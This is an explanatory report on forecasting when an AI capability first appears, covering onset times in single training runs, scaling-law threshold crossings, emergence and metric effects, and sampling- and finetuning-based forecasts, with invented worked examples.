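# Forecasting when an AI capability will first appear: fitted trends and onset times in single training runs

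## What does it mean for a capability to appear, and what is being forecast?

An AI capability is something a model can do, such as adding long numbers, writing working programs or finding security flaws in software. Forecasting a capability's first appearance means estimating in advance when some model will first have it. Developers and governments want such estimates because safeguards take time to prepare. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). A forecast would come earlier than these tests, which the companies ran on models they had already trained.

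Forecasters use two main methods to predict when a capability will first appear. Some fit a curve to results from many models and read off where it reaches a chosen score. Others track individual models through training, record when the capability appears in each, and predict from those times.

### What happens in a training run

A modern AI model is a neural network, which uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input into an output. For a language model, the input is text and the output is a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A training run is the training of one model from start to finish. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error, called the loss. Compute is the amount of calculation a training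 run takes, and it grows with the number of weights and the amount of text.

For example, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained Pythia, a family of open language models built for research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each training step covered about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run of 143,000 steps covered about 300 billion. They saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) per run, with a handful very early on and then one every 1,000 steps. Anyone can load a checkpoint and test what the model could do at that point.

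Two runs with otherwise identical settings will differ if they use different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made in training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine extra runs at each of five small Pythia sizes, changing only the seed, which altered the starting weights and the make-up of the batches. Average accuracy on standard question sets hardly changed. Of the fifty runs now available, only two stood out from the others of their size, and both had sudden spikes in loss. But a single skill can vary a good deal from run to run even when the average over many questions is steady.

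A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a benchmark score is usually the percentage a model gets right. The score is a narrower measure than the loss, which summarizes how well the model predicts all kinds of text. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, point out that loss falls smoothly even while a model picks up particular skills suddenly, so the loss curve does not show which skills the model has learned. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" that affects benchmark scores: models often do worse in real use than in tests, and some were trained on the test questions.

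### A task, a capability threshold and a clock

"First appearance" has no definite meaning until someone fixes three things.

One thing a forecaster has to define is the task, and it has to be narrow. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested small Pythia models on copying a string of text. They found that the same model could learn to copy different strings at different training steps, so they timed each test item separately. For current systems, the task definition also has to include the test conditions. Developers now get much of their improvement from post-training, the tuning that follows the main stage of training, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A model that fails when it has to answer quickly may succeed with the same weights when it has more time.

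Another is the capability threshold, the score at which the forecaster counts the capability as present. It can be a fixed score, such as 50% correct, or a fraction of the best score a given model ever reaches. Liu and colleagues compared the order in which different models learned a suite of simple tasks. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between models was 0.86 with a fixed threshold of 50%, but 0.53 with a threshold of half of each model's own best score. They hypothesize that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early on without being any good at the task. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, also abandoned relative thresholds, after one odd late score in a single run had spoiled the definition. A fixed threshold is the safer choice,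 and this report defines onset as the first point at which a model in training crosses that threshold. Onset time is where in the run that point falls.

The last is a clock, and forecasters use three of them:

- **Steps or tokens within a run.** A forecast on this clock has the form "this model will cross the threshold at about step 60,000".
- **Scale across runs.** Here the forecaster compares models of different sizes, or models trained with different amounts of compute, usually at the end of training. The forecast has the form "models above 200 million parameters will have it".
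- **Calendar date.** The forecast has the form "some model will have it by the end of next year".

Biderman and colleagues treat training and scaling as two separate axes, and Howe calls forecasting across model size "orthogonal" to forecasting within a run. Converting a position on either axis into a date takes extra information. For a training step, a forecaster needs to know when the run began and how fast it is going. For a scale, the forecaster has to guess who will train a model that large, and when. Even then, the date a developer first uses the model internally may differ from the date of its release, and the developer may never release it.

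### Two estimates from one invented data set

Suppose a laboratory trains models to add three-digit numbers. At each of five sizes, it trains four models with different seeds. Every run lasts 100,000 steps, and the laboratory tests a checkpoint every 10,000 steps. The capability threshold is 50% of the sums correct. All the numbers below are invented.

| Size (million parameters) | Final scores of the four runs (%) | Mean final score (%) | First checkpoint at or above 50% (thousands of steps, same order) |
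|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2, 2, 3, 5 | 3 | none, none, none, none |
| 100 | 3, 4, 5, 72 | 21 | none, none, none, 90 |
| 200 | 4, 6, 78, 80 | 42 | none, none, 90, 70 |
| 400 | 5, 84, 86, 89 | 66 | none, 80, 60, 40 |
| 800 | 90, 91, 93, 94 | 92 | 60, 40, 30, 20 |

The first estimate requires only the column of means. Plotted against size, the five means form an averaged curve, whose points are averages over many items or runs. The slope of the line that best fits them is the fitted slope. A straight line, used here to keep the arithmetic easy, rises by about 22 percentage points for each doubling of size and crosses 50% at roughly 235 million parameters. If the laboratory had so far trained only the three smallest sizes, it could forecast the crossing from the line through those three means, which rises by 19.5 points per doubling and reaches 50% at about 270 million parameters. That forecast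 is decent, since the mean is 42% at 200 million and 66% at 400 million.

The onset method uses the last column. At 800 million parameters, the four runs first pass the test at steps 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 60,000, so the median is 35,000. A forecaster might expect the onset in a fifth run of that size, with a new seed, at around step 35,000, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only four runs.

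The fitted trend and the onset times are useful for different forecasts. No finished model in the table scores anywhere near 50%. At 200 million parameters, two runs end at about 5% and two at about 79%, so their mean of 42% is far from the score of any one model. A laboratory about to train a single model of 235 million parameters can use the fitted slope to estimate what many such models would score on average, but not to predict whether its own model will succeed, or at what step. Onset times describe individual runs, but the four at 800 million parameters don't by themselves give an estimate for a model of 1.6 billion. To get one, the forecaster would have to fit a trend to onset times across sizes.

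Real data can look much like the invented table. Baherwani and colleagues trained the five small Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Some of the smaller models never learned the copying task, while all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and at 410 million, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition with 200 seeds per size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could handle longer sums than those in training and a group that could not. Researchers disagree about how far sudden jumps in such scores are a product of the metric. Both papers are recent preprints on elementary tasks. Neither establishes that the largest current models split in this way, and training hundreds of those models to find out would be far too expensive.

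### Runs that end before the onset

One run at 400 million parameters ended at step 100,000 with a score of 5%, so the laboratory knows only that onset had not occurred by then. With more training, it might have come at step 110,000, at step 500,000, or never. Statisticians call the time of an event censored when the observer knows only a range in which it falls, or only that the event had not happened when observation ended.

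Ignoring the problem biases the mean downward. If the laboratory drops the failed run and averages the other three, it gets a mean onset time of 60,000 steps for that size. If it counts the end of training as the failed run's onset, it gets 70,000, which is still too low. The median works better because calculating it requires knowing only that the fourth run was slower than the rest. It lies between 60,000 and 80,000 steps whether the failed run would have acquired the capability later or never.

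The successful runs are censored too, though less severely. If a model fails at step 50,000 and passes at step 60,000, the onset was somewhere in between. Baherwani and colleagues take the midpoint between the two checkpoints, so the error is at most 500 steps for most of a Pythia run. Liu and colleagues had more widely spaced checkpoints, roughly one every 20 billion tokens, and they put every task that a model had not learned by the end into a single last bin. Grouping them this way does little harm to a ranking of tasks by order of arrival, but it would distort an average onset time.

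It may also be unclear why a run failed. Howe separates "budget-censored" runs, in which the capability would have appeared with more training, from runs in which it could not form at all. Howe built some of the second kind on purpose, for example by training models with a single layer, which is too few for the copying skill under study. Both kinds of run may have the same score when training stops, but anyone forecasting a longer run has to tell them apart.

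### The first success and the typical model

In the invented table, the model size needed for addition can be defined in three ways. The smallest model that succeeds has 100 million parameters, the mean score crosses 50% at about 235 million, and the smallest size at which most runs succeed is 400 million.

The gap between the first answer and the last depends on how many runs people train. Suppose each run at 100 million parameters independently has a one in four chance of success. The probability that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is then 1 − (3/4)ⁿ, which is 68% for four runs and 99% for sixteen. The typical model at this size still fails, however many runs people train. The same pattern holds when onset is measured in training steps. With more runs at 800 million parameters, the earliest onset will tend to come sooner, but there is no reason to expect the median to shift.

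Zhao and colleagues found the same separation in their small models. Some runs succeeded at sizes well below the one at which success became the most common outcome. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the mean score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. They also note that published scaling plots usually show one run per size. Readers of such a plot can't tell whether a point is typical of its size or a lucky run.

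The right target depends on who is using the forecast. A company with the budget for one large run cares about the typical model. A government worried about a dangerous capability should care more about the first success, because a single model may be enough to do harm.

### The run schedule

Every number in the invented table depends on choices the laboratory made. Some are training settings, which a developer fixes inside a run: the batch size, the context length (how much text the model can take into account at once), the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) and how it changes over time, the mix of data, and the length of the run. Others belong to the run plan, which covers which runs to start, how large to make them, when to stop them and which models to release. The training settings and the run plan together make up the run schedule.

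Small changes to the run plan can greatly change the model size or date at which a capability first appears. If the laboratory had stopped every run at step 50,000, no model of 100 or 200 million parameters would have succeeded, and the smallest successful model would have had 400 million. Training order also affects the date. Suppose each run covers 10,000 steps a week and the laboratory trains one size at a time, with all four runs in parallel. Its first model able to add arrives in the nineteenth week if it works upward from the smallest size, but in the second week if it starts with the largest, even though the individual runs are the same. If the laboratory keeps its models private, the public date is later still.

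Forecasts in steps, by scale and by date therefore each depend on assumptions about developers. A forecast in steps takes the run's training settings as given and assumes that the developer will let the run continue. A forecast by scale assumes that new runs will resemble the old ones in their settings and length. A forecast by date assumes that developers will go on starting, enlarging and releasing models much as they have so far.

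## How is a threshold crossing read off a curve fitted across model sizes?

A score has to stay between 0 and 100%, so a straight line like the one through the invented addition scores cannot describe it over a wide range of sizes. Forecasters often predict the loss first, because it falls smoothly as training runs get larger, and then convert it into a score. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to the scale of a run.

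### The calculation, step by step

A laboratory starts with a series of small runs that share an architecture, a data mix and a rule for how much text each model sees per parameter. It records each model's final loss on text held out from training. Scale can mean parameters, tokens or compute, but here it means compute, written x and measured in units of the largest run so far, so a run at x = 100 uses a hundred times as much compute as that one.

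The laboratory then fits a power law with a floor:

L(x) = L∞ + C·x^(−α)

*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026), a single-author theory preprint, explains the constants. L∞ is the floor, the loss that remains however large x becomes. C sets the size of the gap between the loss and the floor, and in the units used here it equals the gap for the largest run. α sets how quickly the gap shrinks as x grows. On logarithmic axes the gap falls in a straight line, and α, the fitted slope, is the steepness of that line. If α is 0.15, a hundredfold increase in scale halves the gap.

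Next, the laboratory links loss to score. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which is flat at the guessing rate when loss is high, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near the best possible score. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), a paper on cleaning web text for training, contains a plain example of this two-step recipe. Write g for the guessing rate, m for the maximum score, L₀ for the loss at the midpoint of the curve and k for its steepness:

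score = g + (m − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Setting the score equal to the capability threshold, τ, and solving for the loss gives

ε = L₀ + (1/k)·ln((m − τ)/(τ − g))

where ε is the loss at which a model should just reach the threshold. On a test with four answer choices, g is 25% and m is 100%. If L₀ is 1.83 and k is 10, a threshold of 50% corresponds to a loss of about 1.90.

The last step is to find the scale x* at which the loss curve reaches ε:

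x* = (C/(ε − L∞))^(1/α)

The numerator is the removable loss left in the largest run, and the denominator is the removable loss a model at the threshold would still have. Their ratio is the factor by which the removable loss has to shrink, and raising it to the power 1/α gives the required increase in scale. Suppose the fit gives L∞ = 1.70, C = 0.40 and α = 0.15, and the threshold ε is 1.90. The removable loss then has to fall from 0.40 to 0.20, so x* is 2^(1/0.15), or about 102. If ε is at or below L∞, the formula has no solution and the forecast is that no amount of scale will be enough.

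Some forecasters fit the score directly, without first fitting the loss. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) gives a derivation that makes this plausible for tasks where a model writes out an answer. The probability of producing a correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on every token could eventually fall to zero, and falls at the same rate for all of them, the pass rate follows e^(−c·x^(−α)), where c is a constant. The negative logarithm of the pass rate is then a power law with no floor, and the pass rate crosses the threshold τ at x* = (c/(−ln τ))^(1/α).

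A forecast from loss depends on four assumptions:

- One formula, with one set of constants, describes runs both inside and beyond the observed range.
- The large run will be comparable with the small ones in architecture, data and quality of tuning.
- A given loss will go with the same score in a large model as in a small one.
- The threshold is close enough to the data that errors in the constants don't swamp the answer.

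Fitting the score directly removes the need for a link from loss, but the other three assumptions remain.

### How errors in the constants move the crossing

The exponent in the formula contains 1/α, so a small error in α can move the crossing a long way. If C, L∞ and ε stay fixed, lowering α by 10% moves a crossing predicted at 100 units to about 167, and one predicted at a million units to about 4.6 million. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, in loss forecasts, uncertainty about the exponent matters more as the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs grows.

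The fit estimates α, C and L∞ from the same data, so an error in one tends to come with compensating errors in the others. Each row below describes a curve that passes exactly through two invented results: a loss of 2.10 in the largest run and 2.83 in a run with a thousandth of its compute. The threshold loss is 1.90 in every row.

| Floor L∞ | C | α | Loss at 1/32 of the largest run's compute | Crossing x* |
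|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.130 | 2.38 | 51 |
| 1.70 | 0.40 | 0.150 | 2.37 | 102 |
| 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.178 | 2.36 | 476 |

In the middle of the observed range the three curves differ by about 1%, which a change of seed could easily hide, but their crossings differ by a factor of nine. Treating the errors in the constants as independent would overstate the uncertainty in the crossing. If a forecaster raised the floor to 1.80 but left C and α at their middle values, the crossing would jump to about 10,000. The correlation between the errors can also reverse the effect of an error in one constant. A lower α delays the crossing if the other constants are fixed, but the row with the lowest α has the earliest crossing because it also has the lowest floor.

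A forecaster can account for correlations among the fitted constants by resampling the runs many times, repeating the whole fit each time, calculating a crossing from every refit and reporting the spread. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) drew 1,500 synthetic data sets from its runs and refitted its scaling law to each. It found only weak correlations among its constants, so their strength depends on the formula and the data.

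The floor is often the hardest constant to estimate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the floor varied greatly. Lourie and colleagues conclude that such estimates are unreliable until the loss begins to level off. These models are very small and their loss is far from levelling off, so estimates from larger runs may be steadier.

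### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

The best-known advance forecasts of this kind are two that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 and had made before the model finished training. One predicted GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the run began, by fitting a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The actual loss was close to the prediction.

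The other prediction was a pass rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. This one was extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

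Both results are impressive given the gap in compute, but they are weaker evidence about capability thresholds than they may seem. The coding forecast covered problems that several smaller models already solved at a measurable rate. OpenAI did not publish the underlying runs, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, also point out that OpenAI found individual problems on which performance did not improve steadily with scale, although average performance did.

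The trend reversed on one task, Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time rather than by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, so a curve fitted to them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

### How accurate are loss forecasts?

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) ran a broader test in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They collected loss records for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws, using a formula with separate terms for parameters and training tokens. For each family, they held back the largest models and predicted their loss from the smaller ones.

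At best, the fitted curves typically predicted the target model's loss with an error of about 4%. There is little point in aiming lower, since changing only the seed can shift the loss by up to 3.5%. Fitting a curve is clearly better than assuming that the target model will be no better than the best small one, which gave an average error of 18%.

The accuracy of a prediction depends on the distance to the target and the choice of data. In one test, Choshen and colleagues borrowed the constants for model size from another family and estimated the rest from a single model size. For OPT, a family of open models from Meta, predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when based on a model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% with 13 billion and 15% with 30 billion. For the OLMo family, checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter model predicted the loss at 7 billion parameters to within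 1%.

Choshen and colleagues' most useful practical finding was that including intermediate checkpoints made predictions substantially better. Most earlier studies had used only the final loss of each run. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, on a schedule that depends on its planned length, and researchers worried that this made mid-run losses misleading. Checkpoints from the very start of training did make predictions worse for some model families, including OPT and Pythia. Their errors exceeded 15% with all the data but fell to between 4% and 10% without the first 10 billion tokens. Choshen and colleagues recommend using at least five models, because a single odd run can spoil a fit. They also found that adding a larger model sometimes made the forecast worse.

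A 4% error in predicted loss is small enough for comparing two ways of training a model, but it can move a threshold crossing a long way because the loss curve is so shallow at large scales. In the worked example, a 4% error near the threshold could move the crossing from about 102 units to anywhere between about 12 and about 2,500.

### Does a given loss always mean the same score?

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss can predict its score only if the two are reliably related. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how scores change with loss. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores improved smoothly and followed a simple curve. On the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss improved, some rose and then fell, and others were very noisy, had no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

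The other 61% of capabilities may still be forecastable. A score that rises suddenly may depend on the loss in a definite way, even though a forecaster could not guess the shape of the curve from the flat part. The 39% also comes from one collection of models and tasks. Lourie and colleagues describe their result as applying to current practice and expect that better techniques may improve on it.

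They also found that the trend for a single task can change with the experimental setup. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean curve in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's. The second group had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. The text used to measure the loss also matters. On a test of conversational question answering, switching that text from web pages to code reversed which of two training data sets appeared better.

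The link between loss and task scores can fail for several reasons. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the standard method assumes a single number, average loss, is enough to predict every task. On multiple-choice tests, the score also depends on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong answers listed, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies as the main source of unpredictability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews cases in which models with equal loss had quite different scores, and others in which translations got worse while the loss kept falling. More detailed measurements can help, but the accurate link in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) required losses on more than 200 separate sets of text.

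The more recent work in *Small-Scale Experiments* gives more support to the link between loss and capability. Lourie and colleagues argue that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. They draw mainly on another team's 2025 study, and their own small models fit the pattern on several easy question sets. This is compatible with the 39% figure. Even if models with equal loss have equal scores, a threshold forecast requires knowing the score at a loss that no model has reached, and that score may be unknown.

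### Fitting the score directly

If each step adds error, a one-step forecast might be more accurate. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested this with 130 experiments on models of up to 17 billion parameters. They rescaled scores on twelve benchmarks so that guessing gave zero and a perfect result gave one, then fitted the negative logarithm of the score as a power law in compute. They used the fits to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest model used in fitting.

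The direct method's predictions were off by an average of about 2% of the score across the benchmarks, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which grow when the second step converts loss into scores. On one science test, a two-step curve closely matched the smaller runs it was fitted to but missed the larger ones. In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the direct method's error averaged 4.7% and ranged from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13% on a coding test.

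This is good evidence that some benchmark scores can be predicted over short extrapolations. It does not overturn the finding that many tasks scale irregularly, because the Apple team used selected benchmarks and a fixed ratio of training text to model size. They also left out runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance. Scores near chance show little trend to fit, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a standard fit to accuracy missed the largest model's score by a median of 21 percentage points.

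Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested longer extrapolations. They used checkpoints from the Pythia models to try to predict how often the largest model would solve grade-school mathematics problems, and repeated the forecast with many different limits on the compute of the runs in the fit. The predictions were reliable only when the largest run in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With only smaller runs, the error grew and the fitted constants were unstable.

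The fits by Schaeffer and colleagues also show that a floor can rule out a threshold crossing. Their formula for the negative logarithm of the pass rate includes a floor, which came out at about 2 with one attempt per problem. Taken literally, this caps the pass rate at around 14%, so the curve would never reach a threshold of 50%. Models trained on other data have since gone far past 50% on the same problems, so the cap applies to one family's fitted curve and isn't a limit on language models in general.

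A hundredfold extrapolation is shorter than the thousandfold one in OpenAI's coding forecast. The two results are hard to compare, because OpenAI forecast groups of problems sorted by difficulty, while Schaeffer and colleagues used a random sample of 128 problems. But OpenAI's success is not a safe guide to how far one can extrapolate an ordinary benchmark curve.

### The developer's recipe

All of these fits assume that developers change only scale from one run to the next, which can be false even among small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each model size before picking the best. They could see no scaling law with four combinations per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, so careless tuning makes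 the small runs look worse than they should and distorts the slope. Two influential early scaling laws disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data partly because of differences in training settings, including how the learning rate was handled.

The data mix can matter even more. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on web text alone, general question answering still improved predictably, but code and mathematics scores stayed at chance. The two series covered largely overlapping ranges of compute, so a crossing fitted to code or mathematics scores in the first would not have held for the second.

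Post-training can also raise or lower benchmark scores in ways that a curve fitted to earlier checkpoints does not capture. A predicted crossing at 100 units therefore applies to a run a hundred times larger that uses the same recipe. A competitor with better data might cross the threshold at 20 units, and the original developer may well have changed its recipe by the time it can afford the larger run.

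## Can models that still fail a task show where success will begin?

A forecaster who wants early warning of a capability may have data only from models that fail the task. If every model is guessing on a four-choice test, they all score near 25%, and there is no trend in accuracy to extrapolate.

The invented loss curve from the scaling-law example illustrates the difficulty, this time with the link between loss and score twice as steep (k = 20). If the midpoint L₀ is 1.83, the largest run so far should score 25.3%, and reaching the 50% threshold would take about 370 times its compute. If L₀ is 1.75, that run should score 25.1%, and reaching the threshold would take about 31,000 times its compute. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a guesser's score by about 1.4 points, so nobody could tell from the results which midpoint was right.

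### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

Wei and colleagues made the problem famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) notes that, under their definition, extending a scaling law from small models also would not have directly predicted the ability. Many of their examples used few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples of the task. *Emergence* (2025) recounts that scores on such tasks stayed at chance up to a certain scale and then rose well above it.

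Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and the grader gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

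| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

If a model gets each token right 50% of the time, it will get all of a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test with 100 questions. As its accuracy per token rises gradually from 80% to 95%, its score jumps from about 11% to 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that a gentler measure, such as the number of tokens that need correcting, would show steady progress. They also attributed the apparent suddenness to test sets too small to detect very low success rates.

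If every jump worked like this, one could forecast it by extrapolating the accuracy per token and calculating when whole answers will reach the capability threshold. For ten-token answers and a threshold of 50%, this happens at about 93% per token. But the calculation works only if the tokens are about equally hard. If nine of the ten are trivial and the model gets the other right 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 91%. The formula then predicts that 39% of whole answers will be correct, when only 10% will be.

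*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same point more generally. People often care about the all-or-nothing result, and it is not clear that they can predict it from a smoother measure. Researchers may also identify the right smooth measure only after seeing the jump, when it is too late to forecast it.

Some jumps remain even when models are scored on a continuous metric. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, scored models by the probability they gave to the correct answer and still found a flat stretch followed by a rise on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, also saw sharp rises on MMLU and on arithmetic with a continuous score.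 Using the raw probability of the correct answer, without rescaling it over the listed choices, smoothed the arithmetic curve, but that score was less closely related to accuracy.

The metric argument therefore explains some jumps but not others. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* both review this literature and conclude that a careful choice of metric helps but does not make scores on particular tasks reliably predictable. Differences between runs may cause some of the remaining irregularity, since Baherwani and colleagues found that some small models never learned a task that others of the same size did.

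### Sampling until the model succeeds

A pass rate of one in 10,000 looks like zero on an ordinary test, but it can be measured if the model makes enough attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues use this idea in PassUntil, a method they describe in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. PassUntil samples the model's answers to a problem at random, checks each one, and stops once a set number have passed, in practice one or two. The estimated pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. If the second pass comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 0.005%. A cap of around 100,000 attempts prevents the method from running indefinitely on a problem the model almost never solves.

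Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the pass-rate formula e^(−c·x^(−α)), where x is the number of parameters, to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the pass rates of the 2.4-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on an amount of text proportional to its size, so the 2.4-billion-parameter models took only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest models in the fit.

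Their best-known result, a prediction for the HumanEval programming problems, was off by 0.05% of the true pass rate, the smallest error among four predictions. The method fits each problem separately and uses the loss on correct answers to help with the hardest ones. Its other three predictions were off by 1.7% to 19%. A simpler fit to the average pass rate was off by 9% to 21%.

All the models in the fit did poorly on these tasks, so the forecast did come from failing models, but the target model also did poorly. It passed about 6% of the programming problems in one series and 4% in the other, and only about 0.3% of a set of puzzles that involve naming a film from a string of emoji. The experiment showed that tiny pass rates can follow a predictable curve over a short distance, but it did not test whether that curve correctly predicts where the pass rate will reach 50%.

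The formula did not fit some other tasks. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which the model has to pick up a deliberately unnatural pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, the pass rate accelerated in a way the formula does not allow. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded within the cap, leaving too few points to judge. Extending the standard curve on the five accelerating tasks would put the crossing too late, and a late forecast is dangerous if the capability is harmful.

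All-or-nothing scoring of several steps cannot explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if success at each step follows the formula, success at the whole task cannot improve faster than the formula allows, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a model may contain several internal mechanisms for one task, with a better one taking over as models grow. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data well, but they chose it after seeing the data and describe their check of the explanation as superficial. PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses would hide the model's real successes.

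The closest later test is Schaeffer and colleagues' 2025 work on Pythia models and grade-school mathematics. Besides the single-attempt forecasts, they predicted how often at least one of many attempts at a problem would succeed. With about 100 attempts per problem, the floor that had limited the single-attempt curve disappeared, but forecasts were still reliable only up to about a hundredfold increase in compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit needed a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and the remaining errors were larger. Sampling many attempts makes weak models measurable, but on this evidence it does not make distant forecasts reliable.

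They found a steadier relationship between the pass rate and the probability a model gives to a written-out correct solution. Its fitted constants barely changed even when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But the formula takes the model's probability as its input, so forecasting the pass rate of an untrained model would require predicting that probability first.

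### Finetuning models that fail

Snell and colleagues tested whether a little extra training could show how close a model is to succeeding at a task. They finetuned models, training them further on solved examples of the task. Models that had scored at chance with only a few examples in the prompt often scored well above chance after finetuning. With more finetuning examples, even weaker models improved.

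They describe the score as a flat line that bends upward at some loss:

score = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's loss at the end of its main training, or at the checkpoint in question. B is the score of a model that has not yet learned the task, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at the bend. Finetuning raises E, so models with a higher loss already start to succeed. Snell and colleagues model the shift as

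E(D) = a·(log D)^b + c

where D is the number of finetuning examples and a, b and c are fitted constants. To predict the bend for models without finetuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. This is an extrapolation from hundreds or thousands of examples down to almost none. The bend marks the point where scores leave chance, so it corresponds to the onset only if the capability threshold is set very low. It does not say when a model will reach 50%.

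They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the 7-billion and 13-billion models to find the true bend. On MMLU, CommonsenseQA, grade-school mathematics and a test of grammatical judgement, every prediction fell within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true bend.

They then dropped the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked:

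| Task | Compute at the true bend, relative to the most heavily trained model needed for a successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| Grammatical judgement | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

Almost none of the models used in the fits had begun to succeed. In mathematics, three of the small model's checkpoints turned out to be just past the bend, but they scored under 3%, and the forecast still worked without them. One mathematics forecast narrowly failed, even though forecasts from both earlier and later cut-offs succeeded.

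A margin of 0.1 nats can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's three Llama 2 models scored 0.16% or less. They placed the bend about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, which on the Llama 2 loss curve meant a model of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. No larger Llama 2 model exists to check the forecast against.

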